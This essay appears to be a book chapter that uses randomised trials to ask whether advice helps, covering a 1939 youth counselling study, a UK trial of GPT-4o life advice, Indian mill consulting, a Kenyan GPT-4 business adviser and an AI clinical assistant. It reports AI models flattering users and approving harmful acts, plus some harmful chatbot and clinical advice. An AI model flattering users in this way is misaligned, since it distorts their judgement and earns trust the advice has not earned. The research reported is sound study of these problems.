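The IMF's evaluators asked governments whether they had acted on its advice. An AI company can ask its users the same question, and also whether the advice helped. Two randomised trials let us check such answers against a control group. In one, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, counsellors befriended and guided boys for years. In the other, in 2025, British adults talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes about a problem in their own lives.

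### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, believed that reformatories failed to change young offenders and that a friendly adult could keep boys out of trouble. In 1935 he founded a study to test this. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, call it the first randomised experiment in criminology. The study enrolled boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class areas of Cambridge and Somerville, near Boston. Staff chose roughly equal numbers of boys whom teachers considered difficult and boys whom teachers considered average, so that taking part would not label a child as a future criminal.

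Psychologists rated every boy on 142 characteristics, including health, aggressiveness and discipline at home, and sorted 650 boys into 325 pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got the programme. Cabot seems to have planned at first to rely on matching alone, and to have added the coin toss because he thought matching was not enough, a view the job training studies later supported.

Counsellors visited each boy in the treatment group about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys in reading and arithmetic, took them on trips, urged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their families. The control group got no special services. The programme ended in December 1945.

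The trial was not perfectly random. The staff matched eight boys after the programme had begun, and they put 40 brothers in the same group as the first brother assigned. In 1942 wartime shortages forced them to drop 72 pairs, which they chose partly by how well the treated boy cooperated with his counsellor. Dropping both boys in each pair kept the groups the same size but left them slightly less comparable, because the remaining treated boys had been selected partly for cooperation, while the controls had not. That should have made the programme look better than it was.

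### The men's opinions and their records

Researchers looked for effects on crime in 1948 and again in 1956. By 1948, 96 boys from the treatment group had appeared in court, compared with 92 from the control group. By 1956, 107 treated men and 95 controls had been convicted of a serious crime. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The criminologist Joan McCord, who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, began another in 1975, when most of the men were in their forties. She searched court, hospital, alcoholism clinic and death records and found 480 of the 506 men. According to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995), about two-thirds of the treated men felt the project had improved their lives, and most remembered their counsellors fondly.

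McCord (1978), in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*, reported that the treated men had done worse than the controls. The treated men were significantly more likely to show symptoms of alcoholism or mental illness, to have a stress-related disorder such as high blood pressure, and to have died before they were 35. They had less prestigious jobs and more often found their work unsatisfying. Among men who had committed at least one crime, the treated men were more likely to have committed a second.

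The men's answers are less surprising than they look because each man knew how his life had gone but not how it would have gone without the counsellor. Some may also have benefited in ways the records left out, such as enjoying a summer by the sea or the company of an adult who took an interest in them. The two-thirds figure covers only the men who gave an opinion. McCord interviewed or sent questionnaires to 343 of the 506 men, and those who disliked the programme may have been less willing to take part.

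### How strong is the evidence of harm?

McCord compared the groups on many outcomes. If a researcher tests 40 unrelated outcomes of a programme that does nothing, about two will show a significant difference by chance, but such differences should favour each group about equally often. Welsh and colleagues list seven measures on which the treated men did significantly worse and none on which they did better. If the seven were unrelated and the programme had no effect, all seven differences would favour the same group only about once in 64 times.

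But the seven are related. Heavy drinking can make a man lose his job, damage his health and kill him, so a few extra future drinkers in the treatment group could explain much of the list. McCord also counted repeat offences only among men with at least one crime. The programme might have changed which men those were, so that comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups.

Her second analysis dealt with some of these problems. By 1979 she had found all but 12 of the men, and she compared 241 complete pairs, which she had not done in 1978. She also combined the worst outcomes into one measure: whether a man had been convicted of a serious crime, died before 35, or been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. This was true of 42% of the treated men and 32% of the controls. Treating the groups as two simple random samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about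 1.5 to 18.5 points for that 10-point gap, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 50. This is decent evidence of harm, but weaker than the one-in-50 figure would normally be, because McCord built the combined measure after she had seen the separate results.

The groups may also have differed from the start. The criminologist Denise Gottfredson went back to the original data and found that the controls had a slight advantage on 19 of 20 characteristics. For example, the father was absent in 31% of the treated boys' homes and 23% of the controls', though the controls' fathers were more often unemployed. The 20 characteristics overlap, so one unlucky draw could have put the treated boys behind on most of them. A small disadvantage at the age of ten could explain part of a 10-point gap at 47, though probably not all of it.

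McCord looked for reasons why friendly guidance might do harm. She found some evidence that the counsellors had led boys to expect more support and success than they later got. She later found more evidence that boys who went to summer camp learned bad behaviour from one another. Much of the harm seemed to fall on these boys. But counsellors chose which boys to send, and they may have chosen those who were already heading for trouble. Each camper had resembled his match in the control group when psychologists rated them both years earlier, but nobody had considered sending the match to camp, so the comparison could suffer from selection bias.

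### Deaths after 72 years

Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, used death records and obituaries to determine whether 488 of the 506 participants were still alive, and found that most had died.

| Outcome | Treatment group (253) | Control group (253) | Relative risk in matched pairs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died by the end of 2017 | 231 | 215 | 1.05 (0.99 to 1.11) |
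| Died before 40 | 18 | 14 | 1.15 (0.55 to 2.43) |
| Died of an unnatural cause | 25 | 18 | 1.19 (0.65 to 2.18) |

A relative risk of 1 means that the two groups were equally likely to have the outcome. Since none of the differences was statistically significant, the researchers concluded that the earlier harmful effect on mortality had not persisted. The data don't justify much confidence in that conclusion, because every estimate in the table is in the direction of harm, and the one for deaths before 40 is compatible with anything from half the risk to more than double.

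The share who had died by 2017 is a poor measure, because the men would have been around 90 by then and nearly all would have died whatever happened to them as boys. Age at death is more informative, and on that measure the treated men died at a rate 18% higher than the controls, with an interval from 2% lower to 41% higher. If counselling did cause some early deaths, they would become a smaller share of the total as the other men grew old and died.

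Two other criminologists, David Farrington and David Hawkins, suggested after the 2019 results that the original harm may have been rather weak, which seems fair. The programme probably did not improve the outcomes McCord measured, and it may have harmed some of the men. Two-thirds of the men believed the programme had helped them, so even if its true effect was zero, their opinions were a poor guide to these outcomes.

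### The UK chatbot trial

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran the trial of GPT-4o in which most participants said they had followed its advice. In July 2025 Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each chose a topic to discuss, either health, careers or relationships, and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned the participants to nine groups.

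In eight of the groups, participants talked to GPT-4o about their problem for 20 minutes. The model's instructions either stressed safety or barely mentioned it, called for either specific steps or general advice, and either included or left out the participant's personal details and survey answers. Each of the eight combinations had its own group. In the ninth group, the control, participants talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. Participants answered questions about their mood and well-being before and after the conversation. About 95% answered again two to three weeks later, and the share was similar in every group.

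At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. The control group talked about hobbies, but GPT-4o makes suggestions in those conversations too, and 59.5% said they had followed them. The 16-point difference compares how often people said they followed two kinds of advice. It doesn't measure how many people did something they would not have done anyway.

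The trial could have measured this by asking the control participants two weeks later what they had done about their topic, since they had also chosen one and answered questions about it before the draw. Participants were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that the advice changed some people's plans rather than matching what they already intended to do. But this was a correlation, and the researchers warn against reading it as cause and effect.

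When the model was given personal details, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it was not. The comparison was randomised, so the details probably caused the increase. The other instructions made no clear difference.

### Did people take more care with important decisions?

Luettgau and colleagues checked whether people followed advice less often when more depended on it. They used two measures, severity and stakes. Severity was how serious the participant's problem was, according to the participant and to a language model that read the conversation. Stakes were how much the suggested action could change the participant's life, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take.

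People were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems and least likely to follow it about very severe ones, though even then 62% said they had followed it. The rate did not vary reliably with the stakes, and more than 60% followed the advice when the stakes were high. The researchers conclude that users do not adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences, and that developers should not leave it to users to be careful.

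The evidence for that is suggestive but limited. The estimated link between stakes and following advice was slightly negative, and its interval only just included zero, so people may have been a little more careful when more was at stake. Very few conversations were about life-changing decisions. The chart of results by stakes leaves out groups of five or fewer people, and the highest category seems to have included only seven participants. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of its own advice, so if it recommended a dangerous action without recognising the danger, it may also have rated the stakes too low.

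### Checking the advice for harm

The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o's advice was safe. They had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors rate thousands of examples of advice on a scale from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful), and trained a small language model to predict the ratings. During the trial, this model screened every message from GPT-4o before the participant saw it. If it flagged a message as harmful, GPT-4o wrote another.

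The researchers later read the flagged messages themselves and judged that 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages might have been harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. Instructions that stressed safety did not measurably change this rate.

The grader was 96% accurate at separating safe advice from harmful advice, but that test left out examples with the middle rating of 2, which are the hardest to classify. It chose the exact rating correctly 70% of the time. The professionals often disagreed with each other. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the topic, on a common scale where 0 means two people agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. The researchers dropped the least consistent raters and the examples with the most disagreement, which makes sense for training a grader but also makes its test easier.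 They read only the messages that the grader had flagged, so the 0.09% leaves out any harmful advice it missed.

Still, serious mistakes seem to have been rare in these conversations. This is a process measure, like the IMF evaluators' checks on the fund's reasoning. It shows that the advice rarely broke professional rules, but we need the other results to judge whether it helped anyone.

### Well-being after two to three weeks

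The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety, work and social life into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had talked about a hobby (interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). After two to three weeks they scored 0.02 lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Discussing a problem made people feel a little worse at first and had no measurable effect later.

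People whose chatbot had personal details about them scored slightly higher at the follow-up (by 0.05) than people whose chatbot did not. But the group with personal details did no better than the control group, so the details may only have removed a small disadvantage of discussing a problem.

Without a control group, a company would have reached a more flattering conclusion about the advice. Participants who said they had followed it had gained 0.11 more in well-being at the follow-up than those who had not, and they rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale. But control participants who had followed advice about their hobbies had gained just as much over those who had not, so the difference in well-being does not show that the personal advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better, whatever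 the advice is. Some participants may also have said that they followed the advice and felt better because they thought the researchers hoped to hear that.

Without a control group, the trial could also have seemed to show that the chatbot caused harm. On short questionnaires for depression and anxiety, about 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse or crossed the line at which a doctor might investigate, but the rates were much the same in all nine groups.

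### What the trial leaves open

The trial rules out a large average effect on well-being over a few weeks, but not rare harm. If a conversation like this caused a crisis in one in 1,000 users, only about two of the roughly 2,050 people who discussed a problem would have had a crisis. The researchers also designed the trial to avoid the long, intense conversations with vulnerable people that have caused most concern, and they filtered the replies, which ordinary chatbots may not do.

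Two to three weeks is also a short time for advice to work. Someone who starts looking for another job may feel worse for months before finding a better one. Someone who sees a doctor about a lump may gain years of life without any change in mood in that time. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, researchers detected no effect after three years or after eleven, and found evidence of harm only after thirty. If the UK participants agreed, a follow-up of their jobs or health records would be much more informative than another mood questionnaire.

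The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. The control group talked to one about hobbies, and a pleasant chat may have lifted their mood for a while, which would make advice look worse immediately afterwards. The participants used only one version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, which was older than the update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. Newer models may give better advice or argue for it more persuasively.

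### Flattery and what users prefer

The UK trial found only weak evidence that flattery affects whether people follow advice. The overall sycophancy score was not related to whether they did, but when the researchers analysed its components separately, people were more likely to follow the advice when there was more flattery or more effort to win their approval. These analyses were unplanned, and the participants had helped to shape the conversations, so those who sought compliments may also have been more inclined to act.

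Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in the journal *Science*, tested flattery directly. They first measured how common it was. They gave 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, more than 11,000 descriptions of things people had done or were thinking of doing:

- On general requests for advice, the models approved of the user's action much more often than people did. The paper gives the gap as 48%, apparently in percentage points above a human rate of 39%.
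- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and where the forum had decided that they had, the models approved in 51% of cases.
- On statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they approved in 47%.

These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and the typical model gave such a reply to fewer than a third of the general requests. The Reddit verdicts also come from a self-selected crowd, though it is hard to see why a model should disagree with them half the time.

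Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a flattering or a less flattering chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Afterwards they rated how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

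| Effect of the flattering version | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live conversation (800 people) | +25% | −10% |

Giving the replies a neutral tone or labelling them as AI-written did not reduce the effect. Despite the effect, participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little incentive to remove flattery, even though it distorts users' judgement. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or how that person might see it, which the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*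 offers as a possible explanation for the change in judgement.

The experiments show that flattery changes what people think and intend straight after reading it, but they are weaker evidence of harm. Every participant got either a flattering or a less flattering reply, so the difference could come partly from the less flattering model making people more apologetic than they would have been on their own. In the live conversations nobody knew who had been at fault, and a user who was in the right may have had no need to apologise. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone did apologise. The finding that users preferred the flattering version is more secure because it concerns the ratings themselves, and a company that chose between the two versions by asking users would have chosen that one.

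### What approval and adherence can show

A user's approval is evidence of benefit only if people who benefited are more likely to approve than people who did not. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users benefit from its advice. Of those who do, 80% say that it helped, and so do 65% of those who don't. Among the users who say it helped, the share who really benefited is

(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.65) = 55%

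The approval has raised the evaluator's estimate from 50% to 55%, and asking a million more users won't improve on that. Flattery weakens the evidence further by raising approval among people the advice did not help. If it raised their approval rate from 65% to 80%, the same as the rate among people the advice helped, approval would carry no information.

Users' approval is much more useful when they can see the result for themselves, as with the television whose resolution they could check in a minute. It is also good evidence about the conversation itself. A lonely person who enjoys talking to a chatbot has gained something, just as the men in Massachusetts may have gained from a friendly counsellor. A developer who wants to know whether users found a reply rude or confusing should ask them.

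People have to follow good advice to benefit from it, but higher adherence also increases the damage when the advice is bad, as with the debt adviser that became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. In the UK trial, personal details raised adherence to the chatbot's advice by four points, which is an improvement only if its advice was good.

An evaluator who can only ask users questions should ask about facts. A user can answer "Have you missed a loan payment since March?" from memory, but to answer "Did the advice help?" she has to imagine the year she would have had without it. Someone still has to ask people who never got the advice the same factual question, so that the answers can be compared.

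## Business advice: consultants in Indian mills and an AI adviser in Kenya

Evaluators of business advice can collect figures instead of opinions, because owners usually know how much their business took last week. Economists have done this in two randomised trials. In India, consultants spent months in textile mills helping managers run them differently, and the mills became much more productive. In Kenya, owners of small businesses sent questions to an AI model on WhatsApp and got written replies. Their businesses did no better on average, and the weaker ones seem to have done worse.

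### Consultants in the mills

Many economists used to doubt that management mattered much, because they expected competition to drive badly run firms out of business. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) tested this on firms that weave cotton cloth near Mumbai. A large international consultancy phoned 66 firms and offered them free advice; 34 were interested, and 17 agreed to commit their senior managers' time. These 17 firms ran 28 plants and averaged about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales. Most of those that refused said they didn't need help or couldn't spare the time. The firms that refused had similar assets and management scores to those that took part, but the results still apply only to firms willing to be advised.

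The researchers paid the consultants themselves. They worried that if the firms contributed, owners would steer the consultants towards other subjects, such as marketing. IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, describes what the consultants did:

1. In the first month they spent about 15 days in every plant, including those in the control group. They set up records of output, defects and stock, and gave each plant a detailed analysis with recommendations.
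2. Over the next four months they spent about 15 days a month in the plants of the 11 treatment firms. They helped managers adopt practices from a list of 38, such as tidying the factory floor, logging defects by type every day and linking pay to performance.
3. Afterwards they kept collecting data from both groups and gave each plant about a day and a half of light advice a month.

The control firms therefore got recommendations too. The trial measured the effect of four months' help in carrying them out, which is probably smaller than the effect of the whole service compared with no consultants.

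In the published article, Bloom and colleagues estimate that the consulting raised productivity, the output a plant gets from its labour, machines and materials, by 17% in the first year. Within three years it also led firms to open more plants. The 2011 draft put the productivity gain at 11%, so its exact size is uncertain. According to IPA, defects fell by about half, and the researchers estimated the extra profit at around $325,000 per plant per year. The consulting cost about $75,000 per treated plant at a reduced rate, and a firm buying it commercially would probably have paid $250,000. Even at that price, the extra profit would have covered the cost in about nine months.

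The researchers think the owners had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Many had never heard of some of the practices, and many believed their quality was already as good as their neighbours'. But the control firms also had the consultants' recommendations, and the treated firms still outperformed them. Perhaps owners don't believe a practice will pay until they have seen it work in their own mill. Firms later copied the new practices to their other plants, which is good evidence that the owners thought they were profitable. The owners' opinion is worth a lot here because they could watch the defects fall.

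### Drawing conclusions from 17 firms

A confidence interval usually relies on having enough independent cases for luck to average out, and 17 firms is very few. Bloom and colleagues therefore shuffled the treatment labels, as Chetty and colleagues did for Moving to Opportunity. This method, called a permutation test, works in samples of any size. For a trial like this one, the test goes as follows:

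1. Suppose the consulting made no difference to any firm. Each firm's productivity would then have been the same whichever group it was in.
2. List every way the draw could have come out. There are 12,376 ways of choosing 11 firms from 17.
3. For each of them, work out the difference in productivity between the 11 firms and the other six.
4. Count how many of the 12,376 differences are at least as large as the real one.

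If only 100 of the roughly 12,400 possible draws give a result as extreme as the real one, a result that extreme would come up by luck about one time in 124. A small share is evidence that the consulting changed something, though it doesn't show that every firm gained. A trial can also be too small to prove anything this way. With three treated firms out of five, there are only ten possible draws, so even the most extreme result would come up by luck one time in ten.

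The researchers also had about 100 weeks of data for each plant. Suppose a plant's productivity varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 10%. The average of 50 weeks then has a standard error of about 1.4%, if one week's luck doesn't carry over into the next. Some luck does carry over, since a good manager's resignation may affect the plant for months. Long records make it clearer what happened in these mills, but they are no substitute for data from more mills.

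Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, went back to the plants nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but a large gap in practices remained between them and the control plants. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. Many practices had spread between plants of the same firm, but few had spread from one firm to another, so the control firms had remained a fair comparison. The gap in practices is a process measure, so it doesn't by itself show that the productivity gain lasted.

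### An AI adviser on WhatsApp

Few small businesses could afford a team of consultants. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested AI advice that costs a few dollars per person. They recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Their businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls, and most made between $15 and $340 a month in profit.

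The trial ran from May to November 2023. After three rounds of questions about sales and profits, the researchers randomly gave 322 owners access to GPT-4 through WhatsApp. They had instructed the model to act as a mentor to Kenyan owners with limited resources, to avoid costly ideas and to answer each question with three to five strategies. Owners could type a number to learn more about a strategy. The researchers warned them that the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which parts to use.

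The other 318 owners got links to standard business guides written for small firms in developing countries. The guides served as a placebo, which trials of advice usually lack. The researchers expected them to have almost no effect, and only one of the 640 owners later mentioned them when describing changes to the business. Owners reported their own profits, and giving both groups something should make any bias from wanting to please the researchers similar in each. The bias may still be larger in the AI group, because an owner who chats with an AI adviser every week has more reason to be polite about it than one who never opened a guide. But that would make the AI look better than it was, so it can't explain why some owners reported lower profits.

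The control owners received guides, but they could also use AI on their own. Otis and colleagues report in their appendix that 36% of the owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial. (The researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, says that 80% had never used a generative AI tool, which is hard to reconcile with the appendix.) The trial therefore measures what a free, tailored adviser with regular reminders added to whatever the owners were already doing.

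### How an average near zero can hide gains and harms

The researchers combined weekly and monthly sales and profits into one index and measured it four times over the next two months. Nearly all the owners answered every survey. About 15% of the owners with access to the AI never asked it a business question, and the rest asked roughly one a week.

| Effect of access to the AI, in SD (2024 draft) | Estimate | 95% interval |
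|---|---|---|
| All owners | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Owners below the median before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Owners above the median before the trial | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Gap between the two halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The overall effect is too small to distinguish from zero, and it drops to −0.01 SD when the researchers cap the most extreme incomes more tightly. An evaluator who looked only at that row might conclude that the adviser was harmless. But it is simply the average of the two halves:

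½ × (−0.09) + ½ × 0.19 = 0.05

In the draft, these effects amount to a loss of about 8% of sales and profits for the weaker half of owners and a gain of about 15% for the stronger half. The average effect depends on the mix of owners in the trial. If 68% of them had resembled the weaker half, the same adviser would have had an average effect of zero, and if 90% had, the average would have been a loss of 0.06 SD. A company that tested its adviser on ambitious graduates could report a gain and then sell the adviser to people it would harm.

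If an adviser helps some people and harms others, results in the treatment group should become more spread out, even if the mean stays the same. The appendix shows this pattern. In the months after the AI arrived, average monthly profit was 25,987 Kenyan shillings among owners who had it and 25,699 among those who did not. The standard deviations were 34,083 and 27,924, though they had been almost equal before the trial. The other three measures of sales and profit were also more spread out in the AI group. A few very successful owners could account for much of this, so the wider spread suggests but does not prove that the AI harmed some owners. Any evaluator can check for it without deciding beforehand who might be harmed.

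As with deworming, the average effect could be both worth paying for and too small for the trial to detect. The draft's estimate of 0.05 SD corresponds to a 3% to 4% rise in sales and profits. Typical in-person training raises profits by about 10% but costs hundreds of dollars. A 3% rise on the control group's average profit would be worth about $5 a month, which would soon cover an adviser that costs a few dollars. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, the researchers would have needed about 6,300 owners instead of 640.

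### Can the subgroup result be trusted?

The researchers chose this split before they saw the results. They registered their plan on 21 August 2023, after the last pre-trial survey and about two weeks before most owners answered the first follow-up survey. The plan listed splits by earlier business performance, by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT. The researchers had also randomised stronger and weaker owners separately, so each half is a randomised trial of its own.

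Three planned splits still give chance three opportunities to produce a difference. The appendix corrects for this with a method by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank:

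- Earlier performance: 0.01 × 3 ÷ 1 = 0.03
- Gender: 0.24 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.36
- Earlier use of ChatGPT: 0.52 × 3 ÷ 3 = 0.52

After the correction, only the split by performance still has a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold. The correction accounts for testing the three splits in the plan, but not for errors in the profits that owners reported.

The researchers had planned the question but probably did not expect this answer. In earlier experiments in writing, coding and customer support, AI helped weaker workers most, and the Kenyan trial found the opposite. That is a reason for some caution about the result, though the earlier experiments covered tasks in which a worker can often use the AI's text as it stands, whereas a business owner has to put a recommendation into practice.

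The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. The interval runs from 0.06 to 0.48 SD, so the standard error is about 0.107. With an error that large, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.30 SD, and if the true gap is smaller, the estimates that happen to pass the significance test will tend to be too large. A reader can correct for this with the same calculation as for deworming. Someone who expected no gap on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, should keep this share of the estimate:

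0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.107²) = 47%

That leaves a gap of about 0.12 SD. A second trial would need around 3,700 owners to have a good chance of detecting a gap that size, so a small trial that failed to find it would not refute the Kenyan result.

The evidence for harm is also stronger than the evidence for benefit, because the interval for weaker owners excludes zero and the interval for stronger owners just includes it. The researchers' 2026 article in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that weaker owners did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, but says only that stronger owners "may have benefited by over 15%". It gives the gap as more than 0.20 SD, compared with 0.27 in the drafts.

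### The explanation changed between drafts

The first draft attributed the gap to the questions owners asked. The researchers scored each question by whether its wording was closer to that of a business in deep trouble or one with few problems. One end of the scale was an owner whose shop faced bankruptcy because of low demand, and the other was an owner with 20,000 shillings to spend on a second location. Weaker owners asked about harder problems, but the difference was only 0.22 SD and its confidence interval included zero.

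The weaker owners in the control group had similar problems and no adviser. Hard questions could therefore explain why the AI's advice didn't help weaker owners, but not why it left them worse off, unless acting on it cost more than it earned. The researchers suggested this explanation, since many of the recommendations cost money to carry out.

In a later draft, Otis and colleagues dropped this account after a fuller analysis of the messages. They found that weaker and stronger owners had asked similar questions and received similar advice, averaging nearly two dozen suggestions each, but had carried out different suggestions. Weaker owners tended to follow generic advice to lower prices and advertise. Stronger owners found changes that suited their own business. A cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner brought in a new detergent and sold cold drinks to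 waiting customers. The published article keeps this explanation.

The best evidence for it is in the appendix. In the control group, 41% of weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. Access to the AI raised that share by 12 percentage points but made no clear difference among stronger owners. Because access was random, the AI probably caused this change in what weaker owners did.

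We can't be sure that the discounts and advertising caused the losses, because nobody randomised them. In the control group, 55% of the stronger owners mentioned discounts or advertising, against 41% of the weaker ones, so the AI mostly led weaker owners to do what stronger owners were already doing. The explanation holds only if the same move was worse for weaker owners, which is possible. Suppose two shops each cut the price of an item from 100 shillings to 90. One buys the item for 50, so its margin falls from 50 to 40 and it has to sell 25% more to make the same profit. The other buys it for 80, so its margin falls from 20 to 10 and it has to sell twice as many.

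In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers attribute the difference to human judgement, meaning the ability to pick out the advice that fits. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern of results and did not measure judgement directly. Stronger owners also had more money, and a cybercafe has to buy gaming accessories before it can rent them out. If cash was the obstacle, a small loan might help the weaker owners, but a course in critical thinking would not. The researchers also used survey questions to examine seven possible mechanisms they had chosen in advance, including management practices and use of technology, and none showed a clear effect after correction for multiple tests.

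The two explanations don't weaken the main result, which depends on random assignment and not on the analysis of messages. But anyone designing a better adviser should treat the current explanation as a hypothesis. The remedy might be to refer weaker owners to a person if they ask harder questions, or to offer them fewer suggestions if they pick the wrong ones.

If the later account is right, reading an AI's replies isn't enough to judge its advice. A panel of business experts would have given similar marks to the advice that weaker and stronger owners received. The harm came from ordinary suggestions that didn't suit the owner's business, and the experts could have seen that only if they knew the business.

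### Who has to choose which advice to follow

In the mills, the consultants did most of the choosing. In Kenya the owners did nearly all of it.

| | Indian mills | Kenyan businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the subject | The researchers and consultants | The owner |
| What the adviser knew | What it saw in 15 days at the plant | What the owner typed, about 14 words per question |
| Help in carrying out the advice | About 60 days per plant | More text on request |
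| What the control group got | An analysis with recommendations | A business guide |
| Cost | About $75,000 per treated plant | A few dollars per owner |
| Average effect | Productivity up 17% in a year | None detectable in two months |

The two trials can't show that advice works when somebody helps to carry it out and fails when it is only text, because the businesses were different too. A mill with 270 employees has waste that a consultant can find, while a woman selling vegetables alone may have very little. The Indian trial also measured productivity from plant records, while the Kenyan trial relied on what owners remembered. The Indian trial was too small to show whether consulting harmed some firms. If four of the 11 treated firms had lost money on it, a gain in the average could have hidden them, as the average in Kenya hid the weaker owners.

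Some later experiments with AI in business tested uses other than advice. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised experiments on a large online retail platform, which built generative AI into seven parts of its business in 2023 and 2024, including customer service, advertising and services for sellers. These experiments involved millions of users and products, so they can detect effects far smaller than the Kenyan trial could. But the platform decided how to use the AI, much as the consultants decided what to fix in the mills. The results can therefore show whether AI raises sales when a large company uses it, but they are little help in predicting what a shopkeeper will do with five suggestions on her phone.

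To separate the effect of advice from the effect of in-person help, a trial could randomly give owners in one country a business guide, an AI adviser, or the same adviser plus a person who visits to help them choose a suggestion and try it. If the visits turned the weaker owners' losses into gains, that would be good evidence that the problem had been giving them only text. The trial would cost much more than the Kenyan one because the visits need staff, but far less than $75,000 a business.

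The adviser could also do some of the consultant's work. The 2023 version had no information about a shop except what its owner typed. Before suggesting a discount, it could have asked what she paid for her stock and worked out how much more she would need to sell to make up for the lower price. The researchers recommend giving such tools more information about the user's finances, and newer models are probably better at using it. A developer could test the change cheaply by randomly assigning weaker owners to an adviser that asks about costs or one that doesn't. The most important comparison would still be with weaker owners who had no adviser, because a version that reduced their income by 4% instead of 8% would do better in the test but still harm them.

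## An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics: better decisions without measurably better health

The Kenyan business owners had to judge the AI's suggestions alone. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, gives AI advice to clinicians, whose training should help them reject bad suggestions. Physicians who read the clinicians' notes thought that clinicians with the AI made better decisions, but a randomised trial found no clear improvement in their patients' health.

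### How AI Consult works

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship and treats everything from colds to heart disease. The officer types the patient's complaint, history, tests, diagnosis and prescriptions into an electronic record. Each time she leaves one of these fields, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, along with a summary of local treatment guidelines. The model returns one of three colours:

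- Green means that it found no problem.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern. A message appears, and she has to acknowledge it before she can continue.

The clinician then decides whether to change anything. An earlier version of the assistant gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. The AI had given harmful advice in 115 of them, and 67 of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of cases, but in 118 cases their revisions completely removed a risk in the first draft.

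### The 2025 rollout

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the new version covering nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. From January to April 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. For visits in the main seven weeks of the study, the panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) among clinicians who had it.

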